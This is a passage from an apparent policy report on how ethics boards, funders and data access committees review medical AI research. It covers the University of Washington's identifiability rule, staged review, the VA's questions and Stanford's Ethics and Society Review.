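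The Act does not apply to models developed and used only for scientific research, or to research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A start-up could train its lung model without any duties under the Act, but would have to account for the training data when it wanted to sell the product. This late check could still catch a dataset with too few women. It would do less for patients who objected to the use of their scans, because the training would already have happened.

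The Act's main duties do not yet apply to hospital models. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until August 2028. For a separate list of sensitive uses, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. That list includes emergency triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, so it could cover a public care-management programme but perhaps not a private one. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed regulating most AI in medical devices through device law, which could weaken the Act's direct role.

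A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may avoid the high-risk duties, because device law does not always require an outside assessment of such tools. The lung model could then be subject to stricter checks if a company sold it than if the hospital built it.

### Lawsuits and complaints

An injured patient can sue, but has to know that a model was involved and show that it affected the outcome. This is difficult when a sepsis model gave no alert. The hospital can reply that doctors were responsible for the diagnosis, and the company can reply that its software only supported them.

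Lawsuits are easier to bring when a model leads to a refusal that people can see. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict. This tool estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The remaining claims concern what the insurer owed its customers, not whether it was allowed to build the tool from other patients' records.

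The Black patients whom the care-management algorithm ranked too low received no refusal letter that they could challenge. Most would not have known that the programme existed or that they had a score. Within days of the study's publication in 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm. The regulators could do this because a hospital had given independent researchers the scores, claims and medical records together, which no law required.

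## Reforms at universities: wider review of data and review of effects on society

Some American universities oversee AI research more closely than the law requires. The University of Washington now sends certain projects on de-identified records to its ethics board, and Stanford University holds back some research grants until applicants have addressed the harm their work could do to society. Other reformers have turned to the bodies that control access to data. All of them could act without waiting for HHS to take up SACHRP's recommendations.

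### When de-identified records count as identifiable

Under the Common Rule, research on a de-identified scan involves a human subject only if the researcher can readily work out whose scan it is. In August 2025 the University of Washington adopted a wider reading of this rule for some AI research. *For the Record* (2025), the university's newsletter for researchers, explains that the old reading missed projects a review board should check, because someone could re-identify the people in the data and cause them significant harm.

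The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025) sets out the test. The university treats de-identified data as identifiable if all of these conditions apply:

- a researcher at its medical school leads the project
- the project uses AI
- the data come from UW Medicine, the university's health system
- re-identification would expose sensitive details, such as health information, bank details or illegal behaviour

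The rule has two exceptions: projects for which a certified "honest broker" (an intermediary between the data and the researchers) has judged the risk of re-identification to be low, and projects whose data stay inside a secure UW Medicine environment.

The exceptions make sense as privacy measures. A team that keeps its scans on the health system's servers can avoid an application, which encourages teams to choose the safer arrangement. But a lung cancer model trained entirely on those servers could miss more cancers in women than in men, and no board would have to consider that risk.

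Projects can avoid the rule in other ways. The university did not change the definition of research, so a hospital that calls its project quality improvement never has to consider identifiability. Researchers may complete the worksheet themselves and need not send it to anyone. A project that meets the test may still be exempt. The newsletter describes the policy as requiring review, so the university presumably doesn't want the exemption to remove that requirement, but the worksheet leaves this unclear.

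The university does not appear to have published how many projects the wider reading has brought under review, or how many changed as a result.

### The chest scans in three stages

Suppose the hospital with ten years of chest scans belongs to UW Medicine, and a radiologist at the medical school leads the lung project. The team wants to train the model on an outside cloud service, and no honest broker has assessed the scans. The radiologist now has to apply to the board and attach an extra form about AI. The team will not meet any patients, so it can use the university's shorter application for studies without contact.

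The board reviews one stage at a time. Since October 2025, the University of Washington has told applicants to complete the extra form for that stage, according to the change notes for its *Artificial Intelligence Supplement* (2025). The table applies the university's three stages to the lung model, with checks that Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*.

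| Stage | Work on the lung model | What the board checks |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Engineers train it on old scans, and nobody uses its output in care | Where the scans came from, the risk of re-identification and which patients are missing |
| Translation | The team tests it on held-back scans, and radiologists may rate its output without acting on it | Errors in different groups of patients, and controls that keep the output out of medical records |
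| Deployment | Radiologists in a study see its marks as they read new patients' scans | Patients' safety, the radiologists' power to overrule the model, monitoring, and a plan for switching it off |

The biggest change is in the first row. Under the usual American reading, no board would review this project until the team wanted to try the model on patients. By then the engineers might have spent two years on a dataset with too few women.

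The University of Washington also reads the Common Rule's requirement of fair subject selection broadly, taking it to include checking whether biased data or a biased design would leave some groups worse off. A board can therefore ask about missed cancers in women without relying on the long-range effects that the rule tells it to ignore. The people in the training scans are subjects under the university's new reading, and choosing whose scans to include is a form of selection. So the requirement can apply even if, as a strict reader could object, the women whom the model later fails were never subjects.

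Ellen Marsh would probably still not hear about the project, because the university expects that large studies of existing records may qualify for a waiver of consent. If the team did have to ask for her consent, the consent form should state whether anyone might commercialise her data and whether she would share in any profit.

The ethics board's role ends after the last stage. If the hospital then wants to use the model on every chest patient, Eto and colleagues would pass responsibility to the institution's governance bodies, which in practice may mean a hospital AI committee.

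### Where the staged model came from

The three stages are based partly on medical device guidance, which distinguishes studies that affect patients' care from those that only gather evidence. Tamiko Eto released a checklist for reviewers in 2021 and published the staged model in a 2024 paper with colleagues. The MRCT Center and the University of Washington both cite that paper, and Eto sat on the task force that wrote the MRCT Center's toolkit. The three schemes are similar because one idea spread, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the idea works.

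Eto and colleagues want a team to state, before development begins, what its model does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on it. The lung team might write that its model marks possible tumours on adults' chest scans for hospital radiologists, and that nobody may use it to send a patient home unless a radiologist has read the scan. A board could then notice if the team later proposed something else. A general model such as Foresight would have been much harder to describe this way.

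The staged approach also limits what researchers may claim. A team that has finished only the first stage should not say that its AI model helps doctors, because it has shown only that the model can find patterns in old data.

#### Evidence for the model

Between October 2024 and November 2025, Eto and colleagues presented the model at more than 28 universities, medical centres and conferences. They gave audiences invented studies to review, took notes and revised the model until they were getting few suggestions. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it and that reviewers felt more confident.

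They call this process "validation", which is too strong a word because most of their evidence is praise for the sessions. One host, for example, reported that attendees were "super grateful for the walkthrough". Such praise shows that boards wanted help, but not whether reviews became faster, whether two boards given the same application would now agree, or whether any patient was better protected.

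#### The MRCT Center's toolkit

The MRCT Center's toolkit, published in June 2025, uses the same stages, but a project on de-identified scans may never reach them because the toolkit's decision tree generally doesn't require review of research without human participants. The University of Washington's approach differs from the toolkit mainly on this point.

The toolkit is more useful once a board is reviewing a project. It recommends that reviewers check whether a new use reasonably extends what people originally agreed to, and whether participants know that their data may still be used for future algorithms after they withdraw. For public data, where the regulations may not require consent, the toolkit suggests asking whether people understood how others might reuse what they posted. A board that asked this might have questioned MegaFace, the face recognition dataset built from Flickr photographs.

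#### The Veterans Affairs questions

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried a simpler approach. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) lists eight questions for boards to add to their ordinary forms. Molly Klote, a co-author, later ran the federal office that enforces the Common Rule.

The questions cover how well the training data represent the people the tool is for, what decisions the tool will make and how closely humans will supervise it. A developer that plans to profit from a tool built on veterans' data must also describe how it will "reciprocate to the Veteran community". The form sets no minimum, so a developer could offer very little. But it does bring the subject to the board's attention, unlike the University of Chicago's admission form, which stated that patients would receive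 no compensation.

The VA piloted the questions at four locations. The board at the Kansas City hospital had reviewed seven AI-related studies and used the questions for four of them. One reviewer there said that before the pilot the board had not looked at projects "from an AI perspective".

In the pilot's main example, a sponsor wanted to test a blood test for lung cancer, and both the sponsor and the project had "AI" in their names. Using the new questions, the board learned after several rounds of messages that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew from that hospital and moved the study to another, where it also closed. Makridis and colleagues count this as a success, and the questions did reveal that the sponsor could not explain its own study. But the case provides little evidence about whether the questions help a board find a fault in a real model.

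The team also concluded that the questions speed up review, but it reported no review times. Eto and colleagues object that the pilot recorded reviewers' opinions of the questions and did not test whether any decision changed. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to their own evidence.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

None of these tools requires boards to look far beyond the study itself. In 2020 Stanford created a separate panel to consider how research might affect society, and made its review a condition of funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the panel, tied it to funding because voluntary advice mostly reaches researchers who already care about ethics, and conference checklists arrive after the work is finished (*ESR*, 2021). Most AI research at Stanford went ahead without review by an ethics board, but nearly all researchers needed funding.

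The review began with grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It works like this:

1. Applicants attach a statement, often about a page long, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They must also say what they will do about those risks in the design of the project.
2. HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund on their merits and sends them to the panel.
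3. At least two academics read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases.
4. The panel clears some proposals at once and asks other applicants to respond. When it is satisfied, it recommends the grant to HAI, which makes the final decision.

The panel's exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. After early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely, the review's designers added a requirement to describe changes to the research design.

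One team in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers could misuse it to monitor staff, but did not explain how the design would guard against this, so the panel asked them to. After a discussion, the researchers promised to explain in every paper how the design protects privacy and why that matters. The promise might influence other engineers, but it would not stop a company from copying the sensor and leaving out the protections.

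A later proposal was closer to the lung model. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a project to build an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers. The researchers and the panel considered whether insurers could use the tool to refuse claims, and whether existing racial and economic differences in cancer care would carry over into the model. An ethics board following the usual reading of the Common Rule would not have considered either question.

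#### What the first year showed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the small-grant teams to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every proposal. The review may still have been more than a formality, since in 26 of the 35 small projects at least one panellist raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

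Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and heard back from 23. All who answered were willing to go through the review again, though 37 per cent of those the panel had cleared at once would do so only if required. Overall, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 37 and 77 per cent.

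Interviews suggested a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question, with sensors in buildings as one application. Six others expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to say how. One researcher thought the panel's points might have changed the design if the data had not already been collected.

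Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. They did not measure what researchers thought beforehand, and a few had applied for the grants partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually interested in ethics. They also did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review. The researchers were judging a process that their colleagues ran, so some may have held back criticism.

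The review paid less attention to the reuse of data. Across the 35 small projects, panellists twice raised the use of public data without people's knowledge, and no applicant did. It isn't clear how many projects used such data, so two mentions may have been enough. But Bernstein and colleagues regarded consent and data protection as subjects for the ethics board, and hoped that better training would keep these subjects out of the panel's discussions. If a project uses de-identified records, the ethics board may have no authority to review it. Each body could then leave consent to the other, even though the panel instructs applicants to consider it.

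#### Later results

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million of AI-related research. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up in 80 per cent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. These figures count the risks people discussed, so they don't measure how many researchers dealt with those risks or whether anyone avoided harm.

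One case suggests the process can affect more than the grant under review. A team was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and someone could use the same algorithm to find poisons. The panel considered the team's first safeguards too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for help. This led the panel to develop a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

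Some of the review's supporters now want other institutions to require a similar review before releasing research funds. According to Stanford HAI, they also want someone to keep checking AI tools after approval, because a tool can become unsafe or biased as developers adjust it with new data. The Stanford panel looks at projects once a year through the researchers' grant reports.

### Control through the data holder

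Hospitals and the organizations that run databases can set conditions on the use of their data that neither an ethics board nor a funder can impose. Many databases have a data access committee, which decides who may use the data and for what. McKay and colleagues propose that these committees also judge the ethics of later uses, because they already receive the requests for de-identified data that ethics boards often don't see.

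Suppose a start-up asks the hospital for its de-identified chest scans to train a model. The access committee could require separate accuracy figures for women before the start-up sells the model. It could also refuse an insurer that wanted to use the same scans to price its policies. McKay and colleagues cite research by Shabani and colleagues that found many committees already restrict or flag controversial uses, so such decisions would extend existing practice.

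Some of the committees consist of one or two members of the research group that holds the data, who may have a stake in the decision. McKay and colleagues suggest that funders could set up central committees to support these small committees, or that applicants could get independent ethics review before applying. Requiring independent review could send the start-up back to a board that considers de-identified data outside its remit.

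McKay and colleagues would also add professional ethicists, patients and members of the public. Patients have experience of using a service, while other members of the public may take a broader view of whether a use of data is acceptable. McKay and colleagues accept that a few people cannot represent every community a model might affect.

This would be difficult at some of the most important databases. Clayton and colleagues explain that, by law, only federal employees govern repositories inside federal agencies, including the NIH's main database linking genes to health. The board that admitted Foresight also shows that a committee can see a project beforehand and still judge it poorly.

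NIH instead bars researchers from sharing generative AI models trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories. This rule doesn't require anyone to predict what each model will do, and it applies to every institution that accepts NIH's terms, regardless of the local ethics board's opinion.

This rule makes models harder for outsiders to test, because they cannot easily test a model they cannot obtain. The University of Michigan found the faults in Epic's sepsis model by running the model on the university's own patients, and a similar check of a genomic model would be much harder. A better rule might let researchers share a model with approved testers in a secure data environment, or release it if an audit found very little memorisation. The ban applies to generative models, so a model that only sorts people into risk groups would seem to fall outside it, even if it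 had memorised some of its training data.

### Four objections to the reforms

#### Lack of expertise

A review board may have no member who can tell whether a model's test results are good, so the University of Washington generally consults AI specialists on projects in the translation and deployment stages. It makes no such commitment for the discovery stage, when the team chooses its training data and a specialist could perhaps help most.

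The VA wrote its questions for reviewers who know little about AI. Eto and colleagues reply that a question is of limited use if the board cannot judge the answer. For example, the VA asks applicants to explain how a tool reaches its conclusions, but its form gives reviewers no standard for an adequate explanation. Eto's team has produced a reference tool that lists likely risks and safeguards for each type of model and stage, which should help with common problems.

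Stanford's first panel drew on nine departments, from anthropology to medicine, but had no members from the affected communities. One researcher in medicine complained that the panel had not helped decide how serious each risk was or whether the benefits outweighed it. Stanford HAI suggests that a funder could add one or two specialists to an existing panel, which would be cheaper than creating a new one. A small hospital could hire outside reviewers, but it would first have to recognize that it needed them.

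#### Delay

Under staged review, the lung team might have to go to the board three times. Eto and colleagues reply that the early reviews are lighter and that the team can build up its paperwork gradually, instead of describing a finished product before it has trained a model. Many projects would also stop before they needed the full board. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, cite an estimate that fewer than 6 per cent of AI studies in Britain's National Health Service lead to routine use.

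Stanford's review takes one to two weeks, which is short compared with the life of a grant. But it has handled only about 32 proposals a year (160 over about five years), and at least two academics read each one. Eto and colleagues doubt that institutions with fewer resources could keep up the same exchange with applicants. In the first-year interviews, researchers were content to write about a page, but nearly all said they would not have time to take part in anything more demanding.

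None of these reformers gives review times from before and after a change, so it is impossible to say whether the staged model or the VA questions save time, as their designers believe. The boards could find out fairly easily from the dates of each application and decision, which they already have.

#### Inconsistency between institutions

The reforms have widened some differences between institutions. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires ethics board review of any research using AI, even if it involves no human subjects, although most projects may then qualify for exemption. The table shows how different policies could apply to the same de-identified scans.

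| Who trains the model | Does a board have to review it? |
|---|---|
| A team from the University of Washington's medical school, on an outside cloud service | Yes, unless an honest broker finds a low risk of re-identification |
| A team led by the same university's engineering department | Not under the new policy |
| A team whose board follows the MRCT Center's decision tree | Generally not |
| A team at Marymount University | Yes, though the project may be exempt |

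The second row is hard to justify because the risk to Ellen Marsh does not depend on which department employs the researcher. The university may have started where it holds the most sensitive records.

Institutions also disagree about what the FDA's rules cover. NIH reads them as covering some work on de-identified data. The University of Washington lists the review of medical records among activities it believes the rules do not cover.

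Reformers reply that shared tools will make boards more consistent with each other. Makridis and colleagues argue that standard questions make it easier to compare sites, and the case of the lung cancer blood test partly supports this. When the sponsor tried a second VA hospital, it faced a more detailed intake process based on the same questions. Without a common form, it might have found a board that asked less. Eto's model could have a similar effect if enough institutions use it. But institutions can adapt it, and the University of Washington and the MRCT Center already use the same stages but disagree about which projects enter them.

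#### No reach over companies

The University of Washington's policy applies only when one of its medical school researchers leads the project. It would not cover a start-up that obtained the de-identified scans under a contract and trained the model itself. Stanford's panel also could not withhold an investor's money.

Some companies have created their own review committees. *Human participants in AI research* (2023), a guide to ethical practice, lists a review programme at Microsoft Research from 2013 and a committee at Google DeepMind from 2019. Bernstein and colleagues praise Microsoft's programme for considering communities as well as individuals, and suggest that a company could require review before giving researchers something they want, such as interns or new staff. This could work well in a company that takes review seriously, but other companies can leave their committees out of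 important projects, and outsiders may never know.

Data access committees and NIH are better able to set conditions for companies, because a company that needs their data has to accept their terms. McKay and colleagues expect many applicants to be commercial, since companies have the engineers and money to bring medical AI into use. But a hospital must be willing to refuse a partner that may offer it something valuable, such as the models Google licensed to the University of Chicago. A start-up that dislikes one hospital's conditions can also try another hospital. Photographs and text on the open web may have no committee that controls access to them.
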